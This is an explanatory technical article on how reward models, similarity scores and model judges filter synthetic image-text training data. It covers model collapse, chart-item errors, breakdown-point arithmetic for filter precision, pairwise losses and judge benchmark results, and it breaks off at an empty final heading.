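# Calibrated verifiers and model judges for filtering synthetic multimodal training data

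## How verifiers filter synthetic multimodal data

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Training one requires many images with matching captions, questions and answers. Developers increasingly use other models to generate this material, called synthetic data, instead of collecting it. Some of it is wrong, so many developers check it automatically before training.

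A verifier, as used here, is any procedure that accepts, scores or ranks generated items. It may be a reward model, which is trained, usually on human preferences, to output a numerical score. It may also be a model judge, a general model prompted or trained to give a verdict on an item, often with reasons. The generator is the model that produces the items, and the learner is the model that trains on the items that pass the filter. The same model can generate an item, judge it and later train on it.

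### Why developers filter, and why people cannot check everything

Much of the interest in filtering comes from concern about model collapse, the loss of quality that sets in when models train on unfiltered model output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. Later, its output bears little resemblance to that data and has often lost most of its variety. Finite sampling is enough to start this process. Suppose one real chart in a million is of some unusual type. Even if a generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, a sample of 100,000 charts will most likely contain none of that type, so the next model will have no examples of it to learn from.

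Researchers disagree about how much of this should worry developers. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict, and object that many prominent papers assume developers delete all earlier data after every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise distinguishes replacing real data with generated data from adding generated data to it. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) extends the question from text to models that describe images and models that generate them.

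Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, propose keeping generated data and selecting from it, on the premise that people and machines find it easier to tell a good example from a bad one than to produce a good one. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, insert visual errors into correct answers to train a better judge. They justify this partly by saying that multimodal models insert a subtle visual error more reliably than they detect one. This doesn't refute the premise, because inserting an error is not the same task as answering correctly, but it suggests that judging may not be the easier task when images are involved.

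People could in principle judge synthetic data, but there is too much of it. The chart pipeline in *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) produces more than a million annotated data points a week. At one minute each, a million checks would take about 16,700 hours, so more than 400 people would have to work full time to keep up. The human-verified part of the dataset holds 96,643 charts, compared with 1.5 million in its core. Besides the cost, annotators disagree with one another, as Park and colleagues point out. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces new answers throughout training, and each needs a score before the next update. People therefore check samples instead. Kondic and colleagues, for instance, compared their automatic filter with manual annotations of 3,157 randomly chosen charts.

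### One chart, from plotting code to training set

In this invented example, an item contains a line chart of monthly electricity demand in two cities, the question "In which month is the gap between the cities widest?", the answer "July", and a short explanation. The pipeline in *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) would process it in the following steps.

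1. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, receives a theme and a hand-written plotting function for one of 29 chart types. It fills in the data, the title, the axis labels and the legend, and Python draws the chart.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the plotting code to vary the look of the chart, with annotations, shading or different fonts.
3. GPT-4o scores the image for visual clarity and for thematic coherence. The chart survives if the average of its two scores exceeds the mean for the whole dataset.
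4. GPT-4o receives the surviving image together with its code and data, writes the question and the answer, and rates its own certainty from 1 to 5. Only pairs with a 5 stay.
5. The item joins a fine-tuning set, and a smaller open model trains to give that answer when it receives that image and question.

One model both generates and verifies the data here, and the final check on the answer is a self-rating. *ChartVerse* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order, producing the answer before the question, so that less depends on self-assessment. A language model reads the chart's code and writes a short script that computes something from the data. Running the script gives the answer, and the model then writes a question to fit it. Next, the model solves the question afresh from the code, and the item is kept if the new solution matches the computed answer.

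The arithmetic in such an item is very likely sound. But the check uses only text and code, so it cannot catch a July label that falls outside the image. In a later step that does use the image, a vision-language model attempts each question three times, and Liu and colleagues drop the items it always or never answers correctly. This step is meant to control difficulty, but it should also remove many unreadable charts.

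### Where the item can be wrong

The image itself can be defective. In the electricity chart, for example, the legend might cover the summer peak. Kondic and colleagues prompt a model to look for overlapping text, cropped labels and hidden features, and Yang and colleagues also check for large blank areas and overcrowding.

Generated questions can be faulty even when the image is clean. *VeriSciQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the faults in an existing set of generated questions about scientific figures. One question asked what "exponential moving average" means, which can be answered without the figure. Another asked for the main subject of a plot of an embedding space (a map of a model's internal representations), as if the plot were a photograph. Others could not be answered without the paper's surrounding text.

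The answer also needs checking. In one item that Li and colleagues reproduce, the question is at what setting a curve reaches its lowest point. The stored answer is 0.6, and the attached explanation describes a green line that falls until about 0.6 and then levels off. The explanation is sound, but it describes a different figure from the one in the item.

Finally, each part of an item may be acceptable on its own but not match the others. *R1-SyntheticVL* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a geometry problem whose text requires a closed shape, but whose generated drawing leaves the shape open. *VisionFoundry* (2026) lists missing objects and wrong spatial relations as typical mismatches; its pipeline allows a few repair attempts and discards the whole item if they fail. Mismatches are less likely in charts drawn from code, but they can still occur. For example, if a developer changes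 the colors in the electricity chart after writing a question about "the red line", that line may now be blue.

Errors in reading the image are the hardest of these to catch because the text gives no sign of them. Suppose the image shows that the gap between the two cities is widest in August, but the explanation places it in July, on the grounds that demand peaks that month in the northern city and stays flat in the southern one. The explanation is grammatical and its conclusion follows from its premises, so a judge that checks only whether the reasoning is coherent will miss the contradiction with the image.

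According to Park and colleagues, a judge may pass such an answer because it also misreads the chart, or because it accepts the answer's description when grading, even though it reads the chart correctly when asked about it directly. The remedies differ, since better perception doesn't help a judge that fails to use what it can already read. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, isolate the influence of the text by holding the image, question and answer fixed and changing only the explanation. In their opening illustration, the verdict on the same wrong answer moves from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct" once a coherent explanation is added.

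Li and colleagues warn that a generator and a verifier working from the same figure can share a hallucination, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. They therefore give the two models different sources. A text model writes the question and answer from the paragraphs that discuss the figure in its source paper, and a vision-language model must then pick the same answer from the figure and its caption. An error passes this filter only if both models reach it from their different sources.

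### What the verifier outputs, and what training does with it

A verifier's simplest output is accept or reject. A score carries more information but requires a rule for turning it into a decision. Cai and colleagues collect verdicts on a four-point scale and treat the top two ratings as acceptance. Zhang and colleagues have several judges solve each generated question and count how many reach the stored answer. A low count is ambiguous because judges may disagree with the stored answer when it is wrong or when the question is hard. The threshold matters as much as the score. Yang and colleagues keep charts that score above the dataset's mean, so the threshold varies with the quality of the generator's output, and part of a uniformly poor batch would still enter the training data.

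In *VERITAS*, Xu, Zeng and Chen (2025) have three models grade an existing answer from 0 to 5, fuse the grades, have each model rewrite the answer, and keep the highest-ranked of the four versions. They prefer this to dropping everything below a threshold, which loses many usable items. But a ranking orders candidates without necessarily placing them on an absolute scale, so the pipeline keeps one version even when all four misread the image.

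Training can use these verdicts in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the learner to reproduce the accepted answers and discards rejected items. Preference training also uses rejected answers. Each example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, raises the learner's probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The safety portion of Kondic and colleagues' dataset pairs a safe and an unsafe response to each loaded question about a chart. If a verifier ranks the fluent "July" above a clumsy but correct "August", the pair marks the wrong response as better, which is called a preference reversal.

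In reinforcement learning the verdict becomes a reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which several of these projects use, samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and converts the score R of an answer into an advantage:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the rest. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely, whether or not the first deserved its reward. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. also assemble filtered question sets for reinforcement learning. Where the reward depends on matching the stored answer, any wrong answer the filter misses will be rewarded during training.

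### Counting a verifier's errors

Whatever form the verifier's output takes, the filter either keeps or drops each item, and each item is either good or bad, which gives four cases. The share of generated items that are bad is p. The correct-accept rate φ is the share of good items that the verifier keeps, and the false-accept rate ψ is the share of bad items that it keeps. Feng and colleagues define the symbols for generated labels that are right or wrong; for a multimodal item, "good" has to cover the image, the question, the answer and the match between them. The table uses an invented batch of 1,000 items with p = 0.3, φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2.

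| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good item | (1 − p)φ: 630 items | (1 − p)(1 − φ): 70 items |
| Bad item | pψ: 60 items | p(1 − ψ): 240 items |

Coverage is the share of all items that the verifier accepts, (1 − p)φ + pψ, which comes to 69% here. Precision is the share of accepted items that are good:

precision = (1 − p)φ / [(1 − p)φ + pψ]

For this batch it is 630 out of 690, or about 91%. Some studies report the complements of φ and ψ. Cai and colleagues, for example, report a correct rejection rate, equal to 1 − ψ, and an incorrect rejection rate, equal to 1 − φ.

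Precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier. With a worse generator, where p = 0.7, the same verifier accepts 270 good items and 140 bad ones, so precision falls to about 66% even though φ and ψ are unchanged. The odds that an accepted item is good are the odds before filtering, (1 − p)/p, multiplied by φ/ψ. If φ equals ψ, filtering therefore shrinks the dataset without improving its precision. How far φ must exceed ψ before training benefits depends on the generator's error rate.

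A single ψ can also obscure large differences between types of error. Suppose that 200 of the 300 bad items in the first batch have cropped labels and 100 have misread values. A verifier that accepts 10 of the items with cropped labels and 50 of those with misread values has the same overall ψ of 0.2, but it passes half of the misread values, which then make up most of the errors in the training set.

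The verifier may also give a confidence, which is the probability that an item is good, either stated directly or computed from the verifier's output. This confidence is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 90% of the items given 90% confidence are good. The self-rating of 5 out of 5 in the electricity example is not yet a probability. To turn it into one, someone has to check a sample of top-rated answers against their charts and count how many are right.

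## How accurate a filter must be to help

A filter that lets some errors through can still make training succeed. How many it can let through depends on how often the generator is wrong. Feng and colleagues calculate the limit for a simplified case with one round of generation, filtering and training.

### The breakdown point

In the main case, the data are points in two overlapping clouds of equal size, and the task is to tell which cloud a point comes from. A generator with error rate p labels every point, a verifier with acceptance rates φ and ψ filters the labelled points, and a linear classifier trains on the points that remain. The classifier is scored by how often it agrees with the best possible classifier, so it can score 100% even though no classifier could label every point in the overlap correctly.

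With unlimited data, the outcome depends on whether p lies above or below a single number, the breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If p is below p*, the classifier scores 100%. If p is above p*, it scores 0%, because it has learned the two classes the wrong way round. (The conference poster by Feng and colleagues instead requires the generator's accuracy to exceed p*. That must be a slip, since a perfect verifier has p* = 1 and no generator could then qualify.)

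A little algebra shows what the condition means:

p < φ / (φ + ψ)

pφ + pψ < φ

pψ < (1 − p)φ

The left side of the last line is the share of items that are bad and accepted, and the right side is the share that are good and accepted. So p is below p* exactly when precision exceeds 50%, meaning that more than half of the accepted labels are right. Feng and colleagues make the same comparison in their proof. For two clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin, they show that the classifier gets the surviving points right if and only if the correct labels among them outnumber the wrong ones.

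A bare majority of correct labels is enough because there are only two classes and unlimited data. With two classes, every wrong label for an example is the same wrong class, and with unlimited data, chance variation averages out. The classifier therefore learns the majority label, whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point p* is 0.5. A verifier that rejects every bad item has ψ = 0 and p* = 1, so it works with any generator that is sometimes right. Between these extremes, p* depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A verifier with φ = 0.3 and ψ = 0.1 has the same p* as one with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3, although it keeps only a third as many items. That doesn't matter if data is unlimited, but a developer with a fixed stock of images would have less to train on.

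### One filter on easy and hard items

A verifier that accepts 90% of good items (φ = 0.9) and 30% of bad ones (ψ = 0.3) has a breakdown point of p* = 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. If the generator is wrong on 40% of a batch of 1,000 chart questions, its error rate is well below that point. The verifier accepts 540 good items and 120 bad ones, so coverage is 66% and precision is about 82%.

Now suppose 250 of these questions are about charts with two vertical axes, and the generator gets 80% of them wrong. The same verifier, with the same φ and ψ, gives these results.

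| Questions | Number | Generator error rate p | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary charts | 750 | 27% | 495 | 60 | 89% |
| Two-axis charts | 250 | 80% | 45 | 60 | 43% |
| Whole batch | 1,000 | 40% | 540 | 120 | 82% |

The filter raises precision on the two-axis charts from 20% to 43%, so most of the answers it keeps for those charts are still wrong. The theorem's linear classifier has only one boundary to learn, but a large multimodal model can learn to read ordinary charts correctly and two-axis charts incorrectly. A verifier can therefore be accurate enough for the easy items in a batch but not for the hard ones, and the batch's overall precision of 82% doesn't show this.

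A filter gets past the breakdown point at error rate p only if ψ is less than φ(1 − p)/p. With φ = 0.9, ψ must be below 0.225 for the two-axis charts, below 0.1 for a generator that is wrong 90% of the time, and below about 0.05 for one that is wrong 95% of the time. The requirement becomes very strict at high error rates, where people most want a filter.

At the other end, the theorem requires no filter. The whole batch, with 60% of its answers right, would already succeed in the idealised limit. This verifier changes the theorem's prediction only when p is between 0.5 and 0.75. Below 0.5, any benefit from filtering has to come from a factor the theorem leaves out, such as the limited amount of data.

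Holding φ and ψ constant also makes the example optimistic, because charts that are hard for a generator will often be hard for a verifier too. If φ fell to 0.7 and ψ rose to 0.5 on the two-axis charts, p* would drop to 0.58 and precision to 26%, barely better than no filtering. Developers therefore need a sample with known answers to estimate φ and ψ separately for each kind of item.

### A test with a known answer

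Feng and colleagues tested the breakdown point on a task where they could set ψ. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix stretches space, and standard software computes them exactly. The trained model then served as the generator, labelling millions of new random matrices. A prediction counted as correct if its total error was under 1% of the combined size of the true eigenvalues.

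The verifiers kept every correct prediction (φ = 1) and kept incorrect ones with a probability ψ that the researchers chose. The researchers then trained new transformers from scratch on 1 million, 5 million or 10 million of the kept examples. Without filtering, even 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's training set, produced a model worse than the generator. Accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect verifier, and between these two extremes it rose with p* at every dataset size.

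p* ranked the verifiers well, but it did not correctly predict the point at which the new model overtakes the generator. With 10 million examples, this happened at a p* of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues remark that this is close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem predicts, but their own figures do not support this. They report that the generator's accuracy is 20.2% at the 1% tolerance when it outputs its single most likely answer, so its error rate is about 80%. The poster also shows about 20% of the generated predictions passing the threshold. The theorem would therefore put the turning point near 0.8. The 0.65 is close to the generator's 66.9% accuracy at a looser tolerance of 2%, but the error rate at that tolerance is 33%.

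The discrepancy favours the filter. A p* of 0.65 corresponds to a ψ of about 0.54, which gives a precision of about 32% at an error rate of 80%. The new model beat the generator even though roughly two thirds of its training answers were outside the tolerance.

There are at least two likely reasons. First, the experiment set a lower bar, since the new model only had to beat a generator that was right a fifth of the time. Second, the errors were milder than in the two-class problem. More than half of the predictions that missed the 1% tolerance were still within 2%, and errors in five decimal numbers need not all be in the same direction. An open question about a chart is similar when wrong answers scatter over many values, because the right answer can then be the most common one without being a majority. But if the generator always reads the same wrong axis, its wrong answers will be consistent,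 and the two-class result is the better guide.

Whether filtered data helps also depends on how good the learner already is, which the theorem does not account for. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models on a million generated examples for the same task and measured accuracy at the 2% tolerance. The most favourable of their datasets, which drew on 50 candidate answers per matrix, raised one model's accuracy from 4% to 78.3% and another's from 62% to 82.6%, but lowered a third's from 93% to 87.3%. A filter's success with a weak learner is therefore weak evidence of how it would affect a strong one.

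### A stronger model may select no better

Outside mathematics, there is rarely an exact answer to check against, and an obvious substitute is to have the most capable available model do the filtering. Feng and colleagues tried this on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. The fine-tuned model then summarized every article, and they trained new copies of Llama-2 on selections of these summaries. They measured quality with Rouge-1, which counts the words a generated summary shares with the professional one.

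Three selectors each kept 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the summaries that Llama-2 generated. A perfect selector kept those with the highest Rouge-1 scores. Llama-3, a newer model that had trained on the whole collection and wrote better summaries than Llama-2, kept those with the lowest perplexity, meaning those to which it assigned the highest probability per token. Llama-2 also selected from its own summaries by lowest perplexity.

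Selection by Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama-2's self-selection did better and produced a model that beat the generator. The perfect selector did best, and training on its top 12.5% gave better results than training on every professional summary in the collection.

To compute p* here, Feng and colleagues replaced "right or wrong" with the Rouge-1 score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a summary scoring 0.3 counts as 30% right and 70% wrong. The selectors ranked in the same order by p* as by their results, but this p* is of little use as a threshold. The generator scored below Llama-3's 0.345, which makes its generalised error rate more than 0.65, so random selection, with a p* of 0.5, should have failed. With enough data, it nearly matched the generator.

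Llama-3 selected poorly despite being the better writer. Feng and colleagues point out that φ and ψ depend on how the verifier's judgments relate to the generator's output as well as to the truth. They suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn, and that Llama-3 was a poor match for text written by Llama-2. Self-selection could also draw on articles that the generator had not trained on, so some of its gain may have come from a better mix of articles. The experiment does not show that Llama-3 is a bad judge in general, because it used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is. Llama-3 might have selected better if it had been explicitly asked to check each summary against its article.

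Self-selection is no safe rule either. On the eigenvalue task, choosing among candidate predictions by the generator's own perplexity brought no improvement.

A more accurate verifier can also filter worse than a less accurate one if its mistakes overlap more with the generator's. Suppose a generator answers yes-or-no questions about charts and is wrong on 30% of them. Each of two verifiers answers the questions itself and accepts an item if the answers agree. Verifier A is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the generator's, so φ = 0.8, ψ = 0.2, and p* = 0.8. Verifier B is right 90% of the time, but all of its mistakes fall on questions that the generator also gets wrong. It accepts every good item and a third of the bad ones, so p* = 0.75. B keeps more data than A but has lower precision, 87.5% against about 90%. With the summaries, by contrast, the verifier more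 closely tied to the generator was the one that helped. Similarity between generator and verifier can therefore help or hurt, which is a good reason to measure φ and ψ on the generator's actual output.

Neither of these experiments involves images. The closest multimodal evidence comes from image-caption pairs collected from the web, where the problem is captions that match their images poorly, rather than a generator's mistakes. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) filtered the same pool of 128 million pairs with various versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They then trained a new model on each filtered set and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A filter's own ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with the accuracy of the models trained on the data it selected. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's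 CLIP models although its ImageNet performance was 30% lower.

The filter's own training data did matter. Fang and colleagues gradually replaced a clean training set of 10 million pairs with unfiltered web data. The filter's ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but its usefulness for filtering dropped immediately, and its selections were soon only slightly better than no filtering. In a smaller check, *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) likewise reports that a stronger CLIP-type model filtered no better than an older one. Both results show that a model's skill at recognising images is a poor guide to its skill at filtering. This may not hold for model judges that check generated answers, because they have to detect specific errors, not just judge whether an image and its text roughly match.

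### How sharp the threshold really is

The jump from 0% to 100% rests on strong assumptions. The data are unlimited and split into two classes of equal size, which the verifier treats alike. The verifier also judges each item independently of the rest, which excludes any rule that keeps the top tenth of a batch or everything above the batch's average.

El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, relax the last of these. They let the number of features grow in proportion to the number of examples, so that the classifier never has data to spare. They also allow the generated points themselves to differ from real ones, where Feng and colleagues allow only the labels to be wrong. For a classifier that trains only on synthetic data, the strength of the signal is proportional to

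(1 − p)φ − pψ

which is the share of items that are good and accepted minus the share that are bad and accepted. It reaches zero at the same p* as before, but accuracy now changes smoothly around that point, and the sudden jump is a special case with infinite data. For the chart batch the difference is 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42. For the two-axis charts it is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, so a classifier would do somewhat worse than guessing, where the original theorem would have it wrong every time.

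Their formula also covers mixtures with real data, whose correct labels add to the signal. When data are plentiful, a pool with about 6% real items would be enough to bring the two-axis charts back above zero. A filter that fails on its own may therefore be adequate when the data it selects supplement a modest real dataset.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to treating synthetic data as real inputs with some labels flipped, because an actual generator's errors depend on the input. They study linear regression, where a model predicts a number, and their verifier accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the verifier's own prediction. One round of filtering reduces the random error that the model inherited from its small original dataset but pulls the model towards the verifier's bias, so the model improves if the first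 effect outweighs the second. In simulations with 100 real and 800 synthetic examples, the model improved when the verifier's bias was small and got worse when it was large, with a gradual change in between. Even unlimited synthetic data does not make the model perfect after one round, and over many rounds the verifier's bias increasingly dominates.

More data can hurt when the verifier is weak. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with limited data, a model trained on examples selected by one of the less accurate verifiers performed best at around 10,000 examples and got worse as more were added. A plausible explanation is that the first examples mainly reduce random error, after which the verifier's systematic mistakes cause most of the remaining error. If so, a filter that looks useful in a small pilot could do harm at full scale.

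*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026), the most recent analysis of this kind, replaces the single threshold with four regimes. Which one applies depends on the relative size of the verifier's tolerance, the noise the generator adds to its output, and the original model's error. Some added noise can reduce the final error, but too much increases it. Sheen and Zhou also find that the result depends on how many items the verifier accepts and how their inputs vary, neither of which φ and ψ capture. A chart filter could have excellent values of φ and ψ and still accept mostly bar charts, leaving the learner with few examples of other chart types.

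## Choosing a reward model or model judge

A model that recognises images well, or writes better than the generator, may still filter badly, so developers have to compare verifiers by how they judge each example, how much each judgement costs and which errors they miss.

### How the options work

A similarity score takes the least compute. CLIPScore uses a CLIP model to convert an image and a text into two lists of numbers, then measures how closely the lists align. It generates no text, so it can process millions of pairs quickly. But changing a single word barely changes the score. "Demand peaks in July" and "demand peaks in August" would probably get almost the same score for the electricity chart, though only one can be true. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) notes that CLIPScore often misses errors of composition. VQAScore, a later method, turns the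 text into a question for a multimodal model and computes the score from the probabilities of the model's answer.

To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained model, add a small output layer that produces a number, and train it on preference pairs that people have labelled. The labels are expensive, but the trained model scores items quickly. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.25 seconds per item for its model, which scores edited images. The drawback is that the score comes without reasons, so if a bad edit gets a high score, the developer can't tell whether the model missed the fault or gave it too little weight.

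A prompted judge needs no training, and a developer can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt. But writing a verdict takes much more computation than producing one number, and the best judges are commercial models whose providers charge for each call.

Other verifiers learn to reason before they decide. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write a scoring sheet for each request, listing the criteria, their weights, and what each score from 0 to 4 means. The model then scores two candidate images on every criterion, and the higher weighted total wins. Suppose the request is to make the southern city's line dashed, with a weight of 0.6 on changing the line and 0.4 on leaving everything else alone. Edit A changes the right line but garbles a label, so it scores 4 and 2, for a total of 3.2. Edit B changes only the wrong line, so it scores 1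 and 4, for a total of 2.2. Edit A wins, although the garbled label may make it unfit for training.

To produce training examples, Kan and colleagues gave Google's commercial model Gemini 3.1 Pro the two images and the human verdict, and asked for a scoring sheet that supported the verdict. This keeps Gemini's mistakes about which image is better out of the data, but Gemini is then justifying a verdict it was given. A second training stage rewards the new model for matching the gap between Gemini's scores for the two images on each criterion. If Gemini puts A two points ahead, the new model earns 0.875 out of 1 for putting A one point ahead and 0.0625 for putting B one point ahead.

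*Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) describes OmniVerifier, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to judge whether an image matches its description. Training raised its score by 8.3 points on a benchmark with 16 categories of visual checks. *SpatialReward* (2026) adds explicit spatial reasoning to the scoring of image edits. When a verifier identifies the part of the image its verdict is based on, a person can quickly check a claimed fault. The verdict can still be wrong, for example if the model finds the right label but misreads it.

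A committee combines several verifiers and can include specialised tools. An object detector can count the objects that a caption mentions, and a text reader can extract the labels from a chart. These tools supply evidence that a general model might miss, but each checks only part of an item. For example, a text reader can find "Jul" on a chart's axis but cannot check whether the gap between two lines is widest there.

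### The pairwise loss

*BaseReward* (2025) gives the usual loss for a multimodal reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, this number is the probability that a person prefers the first response. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability assigned to the recorded preferences.

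Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer "August" a score of 2 and the wrong answer "July" a score of 1. The difference of 1 implies a 73% probability that a person prefers "August", and the loss is 0.31. With a difference of 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If "July" scores higher by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs that it ranks opposite to the annotator, even when the annotator chose the wrong answer.

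The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the loss, so no particular score means "good enough to keep". A developer who wants to accept or reject individual items has to find the threshold from examples of known quality.

The loss also keeps falling as the difference grows, even after the order is right. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier with the same type of objective, and this effect pushed its bounded scores towards the two extremes. This is a problem for filtering because many items are partly good and belong in the middle of the scale.

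Bai and colleagues replaced the objective with one that gives no extra reward for widening the gap between two items' scores beyond a set margin. Their model scores each item in a pair eight times without seeing the other item. Each score for the preferred item earns a reward of 1 if it exceeds the rejected item's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. Each score for the rejected item earns 1 if it falls below the preferred item's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise.

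### Accuracy against human labels

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests judges of answers about images on 5,211 comparisons, each with a prompt that includes an image, a better response and a worse one. For exam-style and mathematical questions, both responses come from the same model, so a judge has to rely on correctness rather than style. Experts checked the reasoning behind the right answers, and Yasunaga and colleagues removed the roughly 40% in which it was flawed. In February 2025 the best judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the labels 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

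Accuracy varied widely between categories. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right short answer to visual questions 87% of the time, but the right code only 56% of the time. On prompts that invite a biased guess about a person, such as whether someone is rich or poor, it chose the unbiased answer 95% of the time. The 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did so 21% of the time, far below chance. No judge scored above 61% at recognising hateful memes.

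The public version leaves out the 500 hateful-meme comparisons because of a restrictive licence, which is why *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) counts 4,711. Without them, the best judges of February 2025 would have scored about 73%, so later results on the public version look slightly better than they should when compared with those judges' original scores.

Hu and colleagues built their successor benchmark, released in December 2025, from 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing mixed sequences of text and images, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, they had nine judges compare each candidate pair in both orders and discarded every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Human annotators agreed with one another about 95% of the time on the remaining pairs.

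This selection makes the benchmark harder than ordinary data, so a judge that scores 75% here should do better on a batch with many easy cases. But the filter removes pairs on which judges agree, even when they are wrong, so it also removes the errors that nearly all the judges share, which a committee of judges would miss.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the pairs for image generation and editing, where the most recent results are available.

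| Verifier | Type | Generation | Editing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity score | 51.0 | – | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
| PickScore | Trained reward model | 58.6 | – | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
| HPSv3 | Trained reward model | 60.2 | – | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 60.3 | 65.0 | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompted judge, open | 64.1 | 67.3 | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
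| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 70.5 | 73.8 | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted judge | 74.4 | 74.9 | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompted judge | 75.1 | 77.4 | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with written criteria | Prompted judge | 78.9 | 79.2 | *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, May 2026 |
| RubricRM, 9B | Trained to reason | 72.0 | 75.4 | Kan and colleagues, August 2026 |
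| Thinking Reward Model, 9B | Trained to reason, scores items singly | 67.9 | 58.2 | Bai and colleagues, September 2026 |

CLIPScore does no better than chance on these pairs. GPT-4o, which filters data in Yang and colleagues' chart pipeline, averages about 60% across the four tasks, and Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest multimodal models. It may still be adequate for some of the checks in that pipeline, because detecting a clearly cropped label is easier than judging between two good images.

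The best results in the table come from a strong general model with written criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* starts with a few labelled pairs and has a model explain why the better item won. It keeps only the explanations that lead back to the human verdict and combines them into one set of instructions for the judge. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8 points on generation and 1.8 on editing, with no further training. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B gained 5.1 and 6.3 points. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that criteria written for each item helped two Qwen3-VL judges and brought the 30-billion-parameter judge close to GPT-5.4. Merely asking the judges to reason step by step did not help consistently.

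Accuracy on pairs overstates how well a verifier will filter single items. Bai and colleagues report that the open model Qwen3.5-9B gets 51.4% on editing pairs, but only 30.9% when it has to score each image separately. The second result is far below chance, probably because the model often gives both images the same score and so doesn't pick the better one. Training raised the separate-scoring result to 58.2%. For generation, Bai and colleagues exclude tied predictions from the accuracy, so their 67.9% is not directly comparable with the other entries.

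Small differences between papers also mean little. Bai and colleagues list 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on editing, while *Auto-Rubric as Reward* lists 77.4%. The lower figure is the same as the one Hu and colleagues report for the older Gemini 3 Pro, so it may be a copying error, but different prompts could also explain the gap.

Judges do worse when both candidates come from the same generator. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. The second figure is more relevant to a developer who filters one generator's output. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) criticizes earlier editing benchmarks on similar grounds, since in reinforcement learning a reward model compares several outputs from one editing model for the same instruction.

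Benchmark accuracy does predict how well a judge picks the best of several responses. When Hu and colleagues had seven judges choose among eight responses to each prompt, the judges' benchmark scores correlated above 0.8 with the quality of their choices. With GPT-5 as the judge, this selection raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test from 32% to 45%. Hu and colleagues did not train a new model on the selected responses, and the news-summary experiment in the previous section shows that a stronger model's selections do not necessarily make better training data.

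### EditReward against general models

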